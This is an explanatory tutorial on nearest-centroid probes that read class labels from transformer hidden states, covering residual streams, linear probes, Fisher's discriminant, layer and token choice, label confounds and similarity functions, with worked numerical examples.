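# Nearest-centroid probes on transformer hidden states

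## Hidden states, labels and probes

A nearest-centroid probe is a simple test of what information a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, holds in its intermediate layers. A researcher runs the model on labeled texts, records one internal vector per text, and averages the vectors in each class to get that class's centroid. The probe then assigns a new text the label of the centroid closest to the text's vector. Because the method doesn't use gradient descent (the repeated small weight adjustments by which neural networks normally learn), it takes little more computation than running the model on the texts.

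Suppose a prompt contains the film review "A warm, funny film without a dull scene in it." and then, on a new line, the word "Label:". The next word should be "positive" or "negative". A model with 32 layers produces that word only after the last layer. Could a simple rule already read "positive" from layer 20? That depends on what a layer holds and what counts as reading a label from it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

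A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). "Label:" typically becomes two tokens, "Label" and ":", so the last token of the film prompt is the colon.

Each token starts out as an embedding, a vector that depends only on which token it is (and, in some models, on its position). The layers then change this vector step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a layer as a block with two parts. The attention part moves information from the vectors of other tokens into the vector of the current one. The second part, a small feed-forward network or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the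 vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + a_{\ell,t} + m_{\ell,t}$$

Here $t$ is the token, $\ell$ the layer, $a$ the output of attention, $m$ the output of the MLP, and $h_{0,t}$ the embedding. After layer 20 the vector is a sum of 41 terms: the embedding, 20 attention outputs and 20 MLP outputs. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. The hidden state $h$ is the value of this sum for one token after one layer.

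*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 80 layers and 8,192 numbers for the 70-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, the hidden states for a 200-token prompt therefore contain about 131 million numbers. A probe uses only one of these hidden states, so the experimenter has to choose a layer and a token.

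Probes usually use the hidden state of the last token. Most language models are decoder-only, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and only the last token can draw on the whole prompt. The model also produces its next token from this position, which is why *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* records hidden states there. In the film prompt, the last token is the colon. Its embedding is the same whether the review is positive or negative, so any information about the review in its hidden state at layer 20 must have arrived through attention.

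The individual numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that interacts with it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is little reason to expect a single number, such as the one at position 1,733, to encode sentiment. A label is more likely to correspond to a direction, or to a region where the hidden states of one class gather.

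OpenAI says the gpt-oss models normalise a copy of the residual stream before each block, and many other current models have a similar design. The stream itself stays unnormalised, so raw hidden states can differ a good deal in length, and these differences affect any rule that compares distances.

### From the last hidden state to a label

After the last layer the model has to turn a hidden state into a choice among all the tokens in its vocabulary. *RomanLens* (2025) gives the standard account. The model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row is that token's unembedding vector $u$, and the dot product $u \cdot h$ is the token's score, or logit. (Most current models normalise $h$ once more before this step.) The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

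$$p(\text{token}) = \frac{e^{\,u_{\text{token}} \cdot h}}{\sum_{v} e^{\,u_v \cdot h}}$$

For the film review, only the scores for "positive" and "negative" matter. "Positive" scores higher exactly when $(u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}) \cdot h > 0$, and a lead of 1.3 makes it about 3.7 times as probable as "negative". The model's own comparison of the two words at the last layer is therefore a linear rule with the fixed direction $u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}$.

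Hidden states have the same size at every layer, so one can also multiply the hidden state at layer 20 by the unembedding vectors and see which word scores highest. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the logit lens, in 2020. It needs no labelled data, but it compares an intermediate hidden state with vectors that serve the final layer, and layer 20 may carry the label along a different direction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens favours some vocabulary items over others until the end of the network, and adds a learned correction for each layer. A probe avoids the problem by taking its direction from labelled examples instead of the unembedding vectors.

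A model given only a film review and "Label:" cannot tell which labels the user has in mind, and might continue with "comedy" or "four stars". This is commonly solved with in-context learning, which puts solved examples before the case to be decided and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt might contain a hostile review followed by "Label: negative", a friendly one followed by "Label: positive", and then the new review followed by "Label:". The $k$ solved examples are called demonstrations, and the unsolved case at the end is the query. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho et al., 2024) divides each demonstration into an input text, a forerunner token and a label. "Forerunner token" is the paper's term for the token just before the label, which is the colon in this example. The query has a text and a forerunner token, and the model has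 to supply the label. To get a prediction, the experimenter usually compares only the scores of the label words at the last forerunner token and takes the highest.

This whole prompt counts as one labelled example for the probe. It yields one hidden state, taken at the final colon, and its label is the query's label. If the prompt includes four demonstrations, those solved reviews give the model context but don't add to the number of examples used to build the probe.

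### What a probe is

A probe is a classifier fitted to the hidden states of a frozen model, meaning one whose weights no longer change. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines this formally. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output and produces a representation $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$ along the way. The probe $g$ maps $f_\ell(x)$ to a property $z$, which can be the one the model predicts, such as the sentiment of a review, or a different one, such as a word's part of speech.

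For the film reviews, the experimenter would collect a few hundred prompts with known labels, run the model once on each and save the hidden state of the final colon at layer 20. Without running the model again, the experimenter would then fit the probe on some of the pairs of vectors and labels and measure its accuracy on the others. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists the frozen model among the advantages of simple probes because it keeps the computation needed for broad sweeps over layers and components manageable.

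The most common kind is the linear probe. With two classes it has a weight vector $w$, as long as the hidden state, and a single number $b$. It predicts "positive" when

$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

so $-b$ acts as a threshold on the weighted sum $w \cdot h$. For Llama 8B that makes 4,097 numbers to fit. With more than two classes each class gets its own weights and offset, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), which fits one such probe per layer to the hidden state of the final token, writes it as

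$$p_\ell(y \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell(x) + b_\ell)$$

The fitting minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average over the $N$ training prompts of the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

A prompt whose correct label gets probability 0.9 contributes about 0.11 to this average, and one whose correct label gets 0.1 contributes 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Alain and Bengio (2016) note in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that fitting the probe is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minima.

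A centroid probe is also a probe in Belinkov's sense. Unlike probes trained by minimising a loss, it gets its parameters by averaging the hidden states of each class.

### What probe accuracy measures

Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They describe inserting a probe as asking, "Is there any information about factor ___ present in this part of the model?" A linear probe measures whether the label is available in a form that a weighted sum and a threshold can pick up. In one sense, the label of a film review is present from the start, since any reader can work it out from the text, and processing can never add information that the input lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person who has to react to the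 lion quickly can use only the picture.

Information does accumulate at a single token. The colon's embedding contains nothing about the review, but attention brings information in from earlier tokens. If a probe on the colon does better at layer 20 than at layer 5, accuracy alone doesn't show whether more information had arrived by then or whether the information already there had become easier to separate.

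Low probe accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. For example, a linear probe can fail on a label that a more flexible classifier would recover from the same hidden states.

High probe accuracy shows that a label can be read out, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov attributes this gap to the separation between training the model and fitting the probe, because the model's training ends before the probe exists and the probe is fitted without considering the model's output. Layers only add to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, even if nothing downstream depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes such information as "leftover".

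Suppose a probe at layer 20 separates positive reviews from negative ones without error. The model could still be answering "positive" only because most of the demonstrations had that label. The hidden state would then encode the query's sentiment, but that information would not affect the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, treat the distinction between available and used information as well established. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that even close inspection of the probe's weights cannot show whether the model uses the information. To show that it does, an experimenter has to intervene on the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

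### From Fisher's irises to language models

The statistics behind centroid probes go back to Fisher (1936), *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*. Fisher wanted to distinguish three species of iris by the length and width of their petals and sepals, using 50 flowers from each species. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, recounts that Fisher sought the linear function of these four measurements that makes the difference between species means as large as possible relative to the spread within a species. The method then assigns a new flower to the species whose mean value on that function is closest to the flower's own.

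The average petal is 4.26 cm long in *Iris versicolor* and 5.55 cm in *Iris virginica*. A flower with a 4.8 cm petal is 0.54 cm from the first mean and 0.75 cm from the second, so the nearest-mean rule classifies it as *versicolor*. With more measurements, the rule uses the Euclidean distance to each class mean. Fisher's discriminant function also accounts for how much each measurement varies within a species and how the measurements vary together. For two classes with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and within-class covariance matrix $S$, it weights the measurements by $S^{-1}(m_1 - m_2)$. If the measurements all vary equally and independently within each class, the two rules agree. *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (Fisher, 1938) describes the discriminant function as better than any other linear function at separating chosen classes.

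Text classification later adopted the nearest-mean rule as the Rocchio classifier, with each document represented by its weighted word counts. In work on neural networks, the class mean is often called a prototype. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) follows a method that Snell and colleagues published in 2017, using the class mean in place of a linear classifier's learned weight vector.

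Probing developed separately. Belinkov dates the earliest examples to 2015, when Köhn and, independently, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio introduced the name "probe" for a linear classifier on an intermediate layer, and fitted probes at many layers of image-recognition networks.

Cho and colleagues applied the nearest-mean rule to the hidden states of language models during in-context learning. In *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024; NAACL 2025), they noted that label-word scores tend to favor particular labels even when the query is blank, and that the unembedding vectors of "positive" and "negative" are not guaranteed to be good directions for sorting reviews. Their method, Hidden Calibration, aims to improve the model's predictions by replacing those vectors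 with class centroids of last-layer hidden states. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), they instead used centroid classifiers as a measurement tool, on hidden states from every layer and several token positions. *HatePrototypes* (2025) applies class means at each layer to hate-speech detection, and also uses them to stop the model's computation early once an intermediate layer separates the classes clearly enough.

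## Computing the centroids and making a prediction

Hidden Calibration, from *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, is a complete recipe for a centroid probe. Cho and colleagues apply it to the last layer, but the same steps work at any layer:

1. Collect prompts with known labels and set some of them aside for testing.
2. Write every prompt in the same template, with the same number of demonstrations.
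3. Run the model once on each training prompt.
4. Record the hidden state $h$ at one chosen layer and one read-out position, such as the final colon.
5. Average the recorded hidden states of each class to get its centroid.
6. For a held-out prompt, record $h$ at the same layer and position and measure its similarity to each centroid.
7. Predict the class whose centroid is most similar.

For a class $y$ with $n_y$ training prompts, the centroid is

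$$c_y = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} h_i$$

Hidden Calibration uses the negative Euclidean distance as its similarity function (there are others, such as cosine similarity), so it predicts the class with the nearest centroid:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \lVert h - c_y \rVert$$

Squared distances give the same winner and save taking a square root.

In a small example, each hidden state has only two numbers. Three positive reviews have the states (3,1), (5,1) and (4,4), and three negative ones have (1,3), (0,5) and (2,4). The positive centroid is (4,2) and the negative centroid is (1,4). A new review has the state (3,2). Its squared distance is $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$ to the positive centroid and $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ to the negative centroid, so the probe predicts "positive".

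Real hidden states are longer, but the arithmetic is the same. In pseudocode:

```
# build the centroids
for prompt, label in training_prompts:
    h = hidden_state(model, prompt, layer, position)
    total[label] += h
    count[label] += 1
for label in labels:
    centroid[label] = total[label] / count[label]

# label a new prompt
h = hidden_state(model, new_prompt, layer, position)
return label with smallest ||h - centroid[label]||^2
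```

Cho and colleagues use Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of film reviews, as one of their datasets. Their template is the word "Input:", the review, and then "Label:". For each label, they average the hidden states of the prompts whose query has that true label. In the main experiments they average 16 prompts per class, or 32 in total for the film reviews, and test on 512 others. The rule doesn't use the scores of the label words, so a label can be several tokens long. The methods that compare those scores needed one-token labels in the same experiments.

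The code can discard each hidden state after adding it to the running total, so the probe stores only one vector per class, each as long as a hidden state. For two classes in Llama 8B, that is 8,192 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes at four bytes each. A prediction takes a similar number of subtractions and multiplications, which is negligible next to the billions of operations needed to run the model on the prompt. A nearest-neighbour method that Cho and colleagues tested for comparison stores a vector as long as the whole vocabulary for every training prompt. They also used a simple classifier so that, if it did well, they could credit the hidden states rather than the classifier.

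### Keeping the prompts alike

Step 2 matters because a centroid depends on everything the training prompts have in common, including their format and subject. Cho and colleagues tested this on OPT-2.7B with four datasets that share the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". They measured macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives every class equal weight. Centroids from the same dataset improved on the model's ordinary label-word predictions by about 39 points on restaurant reviews and about 37 on laptop reviews. When they swapped the centroids of these two datasets, the gains fell to 21 and 29 points. Every other swap among the four datasets gave between −4 and +10 points. A model therefore has no single "positive" centroid that can be computed once and reused across datasets, even when the labels are the same.

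Changing the number of demonstrations in the prompt can also move the centroids. On a poetry dataset, when the test prompts had one demonstration, centroids computed from prompts with none gained 0.2 points, while centroids computed from prompts with one gained 21.5. On news topics, the mismatched centroids gained 42.4 points and the matching ones 41.0. Since the effect of a mismatch can't be known in advance, it is safer to use the same number of demonstrations for computing the centroids and for making predictions.

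Small punctuation changes may matter less. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) looks for directions in the hidden states that separate true statements from false ones, using prompts that ask whether a statement is correct. Ending these prompts with a period instead of a colon produced very similar directions, especially in later layers. Removing the word "Answer" at the end changed the directions more, making them close to those for statements with no question. Hidden states at the last token apparently depend on whether the prompt calls for an answer at that point.

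### Which token to read

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common choices for the hidden state, which are the last token's state and the average over all tokens of the model's response. For in-context learning, the last token is the query's forerunner token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) also uses the last token of the prompt, before the model starts answering. A response average includes the words of the answer, so it can't show what the model had worked out beforehand.

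Programs usually run many prompts at once and add meaningless padding tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. If the padding comes at the end, the last token in the list is padding, so *HatePrototypes* takes the last token that isn't.

In a demonstration, the label token comes one place after the colon and is the word "positive" or "negative", so its embedding already contains the answer. If embeddings depend only on the token, then at layer 0, before any processing, all the "positive" tokens sit at one point and all the "negative" tokens at another. The two centroids fall exactly on these points, so the probe reaches 100% accuracy without any information about the review. The residual stream carries the embedding upward, so the leak can persist in later layers. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* omits label tokens from its main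 centroid test for this reason.

At layer 0, the colon's hidden state is the same in every prompt, so the two centroids coincide and the probe can only guess. A label printed after the colon doesn't affect the colon's hidden state at any layer, because the colon can't attend to later tokens. The experimenter can therefore probe the colon in a solved example with no more risk of leaking the label than at the end of a prompt.

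Another option is pooling, which combines the hidden states of many tokens into one vector per text. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a text at each layer and calls the result a "centroid vector", although a class centroid would be the average of these vectors over all the texts in a class. Pooling makes sense when the property runs through the whole text, as a writer's style does. For a film review, though, it includes the hidden states of early tokens, which the model computes before reaching the sentence that gives the verdict.

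Hidden states for training and test prompts need to come from the same token position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) fits a direction to last-token hidden states and uses it to score every token. Taking the highest of these scores worked less well than scoring the last token alone. The class means and the scatter around them can differ between positions, so a direction fitted to the last token may not suit the others. The experiment doesn't show that pooling scores across tokens is worse in general, because it didn't refit the direction on all the positions.

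*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* avoids choosing a single token and layer by summarising the tokens within each layer and then combining the layers. Its versions range from direct pooling to a trained module with up to 35 million parameters. The larger versions lose the main advantage of a centroid probe, which is that it needs no training.

### Which layer to read

Each layer needs its own centroids, because every layer adds to the residual stream and so moves the hidden states. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four open models 2,256 factual questions and computed one centroid per answer at every layer. Rana chose the questions so that many would share an answer (several people are citizens of Argentina, for example). The distance between the centroids of a model's wrong answer and the right answer grew from 3–5% of the length of a hidden state a fifth of the way through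 the network to 42–49% nine tenths of the way through.

Testing all the layers takes little extra computation, since one run of the model produces every layer's hidden states. For Llama 8B and two classes, the centroids of all 32 layers take about one megabyte. The experimenter should use only training prompts to pick the best layer, because picking the one that does best on the test prompts would make the result look better than it is. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* compares layers on 216 training texts, then tests the selected layer once on 54 others.

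It can be unclear which layer an experiment has used, because some programs count the embedding as layer 0, which shifts every later index by one. A contributor to the Hugging Face forum discussion *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* also points out that some models normalise the final hidden state before returning it. The last point on a plot of accuracy by layer may then come from a different kind of vector than the earlier points.

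### What the labels stand for

The label in step 1 can be the input's true class or the model's answer, depending on which one the probe is meant to predict. The two mostly match if the model is usually right. Hidden Calibration uses true labels because it is meant to classify reviews correctly.

Rana uses the model's answers. If a model wrongly says that a person is a citizen of Chile, the question's hidden state counts toward the centroid for Chile. Rana tested these centroids near the end of the network, on questions about people, towns and films that had played no part in building them. The nearest centroid matched the model's answer for 86–94% of the questions, depending on the model. Centroids built from the true answers identified the true answer for only 61–75%. The models themselves answered 48–67% of the plainly worded questions correctly, so many hidden states belonged to one country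 by the facts and to another by the model's reply. (Rana rescaled the hidden states before measuring distances, as a few of their dimensions are much larger than the rest.)

Labeling these questions with the model's answers would give about 90% accuracy at this layer, compared with 65% for the correct answers. The first figure measures how well the layer predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true, and the second measures how well it predicts the facts. An experimenter who saw only the 65% might conclude that the layer carries little information about countries.

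Other labels come from what the model does after its hidden state is read. *From Behavior to Mechanism* labels prompts in which values conflict by how the model then responds. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) label each question by whether the model answers it correctly, and read the hidden state before the model produces any tokens. Both papers use trained linear probes, but a centroid probe could use the same labels.

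A label can also stand in for something that usually accompanies it. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied hidden states at the end of a model's answers. The answers varied in whether they were correct and in whether the model endorsed them when asked in a separate turn. In Lu's example, the model judges 197 to be a correct answer to "What is 14 x 14?" with probability 0.86, although the product is 196.

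Most of the time truth and endorsement agree, and this affects the centroids. Following Lu's simple additive model, suppose that a correct answer adds a vector $a$ to the hidden state and a wrong one subtracts it, while endorsement adds a vector $b$ and rejection subtracts it. If the model endorses 90% of the correct answers and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, the difference between the centroids is

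$$c_{\text{correct}} - c_{\text{wrong}} = 2a + 1.6\,b$$

The endorsements make up a large part of the difference, even though the experimenter never used them. If $b$ is longer than $a$, the endorsements can dominate the difference.

Lu found this pattern in real models. He took the difference between the mean hidden states of correct and wrong answers in one domain, such as mathematics, and used it to rank answers in another, such as questions about film actors. In all eight comparisons, across four models, the ranking tended to put wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. This shows that a probe whose labels are "correct" and "wrong" may be tracking the model's opinion. Lu kept only cases in which the model was fairly confident of its verdict, so the result doesn't show how often the model's verdicts conflict with the truth in ordinary use.

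### Why the Euclidean rule is linear

With two classes, comparing distances to the centroids $c_1$ and $c_0$ amounts to computing a weighted sum and checking it against a threshold. To see this, expand both squared distances:

$$\lVert h-c_0\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,c_0\cdot h + \lVert c_0\rVert^2$$

$$\lVert h-c_1\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,c_1\cdot h + \lVert c_1\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the only one that isn't linear in $h$, and it cancels when one subtracts the second line from the first. Half of the difference is

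$$s(h) = (c_1-c_0)\cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert c_1\rVert^2-\lVert c_0\rVert^2\right)$$

This score is positive exactly when $h$ is nearer to $c_1$ than to $c_0$. The centroid probe therefore has the same form as the linear probe $w \cdot h + b > 0$, with weights $w = c_1 - c_0$ and threshold $-b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\|c_1\|^2 - \|c_0\|^2)$.

In the example, $w = (4,2)-(1,4) = (3,-2)$. The centroids' squared lengths are 20 and 17, so the threshold is half their difference, 1.5. For the test state (3,2), the weighted sum is $3\cdot 3 - 2\cdot 2 = 5$, so the score is $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$. This agrees with the squared distances to the centroids, 8 and 1, since half their difference is also 3.5.

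The points with a score of zero are equally far from both centroids. In two dimensions, they form the line that crosses the segment between the centroids at a right angle at its midpoint, here (2.5, 3). In 4,096 dimensions, they form a hyperplane, a flat surface with 4,095 dimensions. The boundary stays at the midpoint even if 90% of the training prompts are positive, because the centroids don't depend on how common each class is.

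*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced a closely related method, mass-mean probing, to find directions that separate true statements from false ones. Mass-mean probing also takes its direction from the class means, but its threshold depends on the version. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses the weights $c_1 - c_0$ with a threshold of zero, so the boundary passes through the origin instead of the midpoint between the centroids. In the example, the state (2, 2.5) has a weighted sum of 1, so the zero-threshold rule labels it positive even though the negative centroid is nearer. This rule and the nearest-centroid rule agree on every state only if the centroids have equal length. Subtracting the midpoint from all the hidden states first makes the lengths equal.

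With more than two classes, every class gets a linear score of its own:

$$s_y(h) = c_y\cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert c_y\rVert^2$$

The highest score marks the nearest centroid. If the example also had a neutral class with its centroid at (2,0), the test state would score 6 for positive, 4 for neutral and 2.5 for negative. The boundary between any two classes is again a hyperplane halfway between their centroids. Together these boundaries divide the space into one region per class, called a Voronoi cell. Each cell has flat sides and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the cell stays inside it.

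The prediction depends only on the directions in which the centroids differ. Two centroids lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and six span at most five dimensions. Moving a hidden state at right angles to these directions changes its squared distance to every centroid by the same amount, so the nearest centroid stays the same. In Llama 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, a six-class probe therefore uses at most five directions, and a two-class probe uses one.

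The set of candidates also affects how hard the prediction is. Rana compares a question about a country only with the centroids of the 24 countries in the dataset, so guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Sports have ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

### One cluster per class

A centroid represents a class well if the hidden states of that class cluster around it. But this average can be computed even when no hidden state is close to it.

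Changing the positive states in the example to (0,1), (0,3), (8,1) and (8,3), while keeping the three negative states, splits the positive class into two clusters, one on the left and one on the right. The positive centroid is still (4,2), so the probe does not change. But (4,2) lies in neither cluster, and every positive state is about 4.1 away from it. The two positive states on the left are closer to the negative centroid (1,4), so the probe labels them negative and gets five of the seven training states right.

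Another linear rule, a horizontal boundary at height 3.5, is more accurate than the centroid rule and classifies six of the seven points correctly. Using two centroids for the positive class, (0,2) and (8,2), classifies all seven correctly. A centroid probe can therefore have low accuracy because a class has several clusters, even when the layer separates the labels well.

Texts with a label such as "hate speech" may form several clusters because they vary so much. *HatePrototypes* uses one centroid for hate and one for everything else, then checks the accuracy for several kinds of implicit hate, including irony, group stereotypes and incitement. Accuracy was lowest for incitement. With models fine-tuned on other hate-speech datasets, the probe recognised only 40–58% of it. Many of the missed examples were phrased as neutral or even positive calls to action. Incitement may form a separate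 cluster, or the model may fail to recognise such sentences as hateful, and accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which.

A more direct test is to build the centroid from one part of a class and try it on another part. Rana did this with countries, which were the answers to questions about people, towns and films. If each type of question had its own cluster, a centroid from one type would fail on the others. Near the end of Llama-3.1-8B, centroids from a single type of question identified the model's answer to the other types 91% of the time, compared with 94% for centroids averaged over all types. For these labels, one centroid per class was a reasonable summary. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the four models, centroids from a single type reached only 76%.

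## Choosing the similarity function

A centroid probe's prediction can depend on the similarity function. Hidden Calibration uses negative Euclidean distance. The other main options are the dot product, cosine similarity, cosine similarity after subtracting a mean from every vector, and distance after whitening (Mahalanobis distance).

### Five functions and their boundaries

With two classes, the decision boundary is the set of states that score equally for both centroids. In the table, $m$ is the mean that the experimenter subtracts, $S$ is the within-class covariance matrix, and $a^\top b$ is the dot product $a \cdot b$.

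| Similarity function | Score for class $y$ | Boundary between classes 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | $c_y \cdot h$ | $(c_1 - c_0)\cdot h = 0$ |
| Negative Euclidean distance | $-\lVert h - c_y\rVert$ | $(c_1 - c_0)\cdot h = \tfrac12(\lVert c_1\rVert^2 - \lVert c_0\rVert^2)$ |
| Cosine | $\dfrac{c_y\cdot h}{\lVert c_y\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$ | $\left(\dfrac{c_1}{\lVert c_1\rVert} - \dfrac{c_0}{\lVert c_0\rVert}\right)\cdot h = 0$ |
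| Cosine after subtracting the mean | $\dfrac{(c_y-m)\cdot(h-m)}{\lVert c_y-m\rVert\,\lVert h-m\rVert}$ | $\left(\dfrac{c_1-m}{\lVert c_1-m\rVert} - \dfrac{c_0-m}{\lVert c_0-m\rVert}\right)\cdot (h-m) = 0$ |
| Negative distance after whitening | $-\sqrt{(h-c_y)^\top S^{-1}(h-c_y)}$ | $(c_1-c_0)^\top S^{-1}h = \tfrac12(c_1^\top S^{-1}c_1 - c_0^\top S^{-1}c_0)$ |

All five boundaries are flat. The dot-product and Euclidean boundaries are both perpendicular to $c_1 - c_0$, but the dot-product boundary passes through the origin and the Euclidean one through the midpoint between the centroids. Cosine compares only angles, so its boundary also passes through the origin and bisects the angle between the centroids.

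The first three functions classify identically whenever the centroids have equal length $r$. The Euclidean threshold is then $\tfrac12(r^2 - r^2) = 0$, the same as the dot product's. The cosine boundary is $\tfrac1r(c_1-c_0)\cdot h = 0$, and multiplying by $r$ gives the dot product's boundary. The functions also agree for more than two classes, because the Euclidean score $c_y\cdot h - \tfrac12\lVert c_y\rVert^2$ then differs from the dot product by the same constant for every class.

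In the running example, the positive centroid (4,2) has length 4.47 and the negative centroid (1,4) has length 4.12, so the similarity functions can disagree. The state (1,1) has a squared distance of 10 to the positive centroid and 9 to the negative one, so the Euclidean rule labels it negative. Its cosine similarities are 0.949 and 0.857, and its dot products are 6 and 5, so both of those rules label it positive.

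For the state (3,4), the dot product gives a different label from cosine similarity and squared distance. Its dot products with the positive and negative centroids are 20 and 19, which gives "positive", while its cosines (0.894 and 0.922) and squared distances (5 and 4) give "negative". The positive centroid has the larger dot product here only because it is longer.

Subtracting the same mean $m$ from the state and the centroids changes cosines but not Euclidean distances. With two classes, if $m$ is the midpoint between the centroids, the shifted centroids have equal length and point in opposite directions, so cosine similarity gives exactly the same decision boundary as Euclidean distance. The state (1,1) is then classified as negative under both.

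The mean of all the training prompts is a riskier choice for $m$, because it equals the midpoint only if the classes have the same number of prompts. If 90% of the prompts are positive, that mean is (3.7, 2.2), and the cosine boundary passes through it. The probe then labels the test state (3,2) negative, although it is much closer to the positive centroid. Averaging the centroids instead of the prompts avoids this. With three or more classes, the shifted centroids can differ in length, so cosine and Euclidean distance can still disagree.

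### A shared offset

The hidden states of a transformer often share a large component. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. If the states pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be zero. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh describes such states as lying in a narrow cone. This unevenness is usually called anisotropy.

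The size of the offset differs between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average cosines between different prompts of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines of 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.62 for Qwen-3-8B and 0.21 for Mistral-7B in late layers during conversations. The prompts for a centroid probe all share a template, so their hidden states may be more similar than those of unrelated texts.

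When hidden states share an offset, their centroids have the same offset. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) warns that such centroids all have high cosine similarity to one another, regardless of what distinguishes them. The warning is about centroids of unsupervised clusters, but the same arithmetic applies to class centroids.

Suppose every vector in the running example has a third coordinate equal to 50. The state (1,1,50) then has a cosine of 0.9980 with the positive centroid and 0.9982 with the negative one. The values are almost equal, but the negative centroid now ranks higher, as it does under Euclidean distance. When a shared offset like this is much longer than the differences between states, the angle between two states is roughly the distance between them, measured perpendicular to the offset, divided by the offset's length. Cosine similarity then ranks the centroids much as Euclidean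 distance would if it ignored the component along the offset.

A shared offset therefore makes cosine values hard to interpret, but it doesn't necessarily make the predictions worse. Two centroids with a cosine of 0.998 may still separate their classes perfectly. Subtracting the mean spreads the values out.

Centring has mixed effects. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) measures how well similarities between the hidden states for demographic groups match survey data. Across all pairs of groups, centring raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301. But within each of the three types of group tested with centring, the correlation fell, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. In the conversations that Sun and colleagues studied, centring hardly changed the accuracy of a cosine-based classifier.

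### A few very large dimensions

A few coordinates can contain most of the common component. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls these coordinates "rogue dimensions". In the last layer of XLNet, an older language model, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

They distinguished a coordinate's average size from how much it varies. A large but constant coordinate raises every cosine without determining which pairs are most similar, while a large coordinate that varies a lot can determine almost every comparison. To measure how much one coordinate affected the comparisons, they removed the one that contributed most to the average cosine and computed the cosines again. The new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's last layer, and 5% in layer 11 of BERT. They reached similar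 conclusions for Euclidean distance.

Newer models have the problem to different degrees. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) found that the most variable coordinate held 41% of the total variance in GPT-2, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and 3% in Mistral-7B. Even 3% is a lot, because if all 4,096 coordinates in Mistral-7B varied equally, each would hold about 0.02%.

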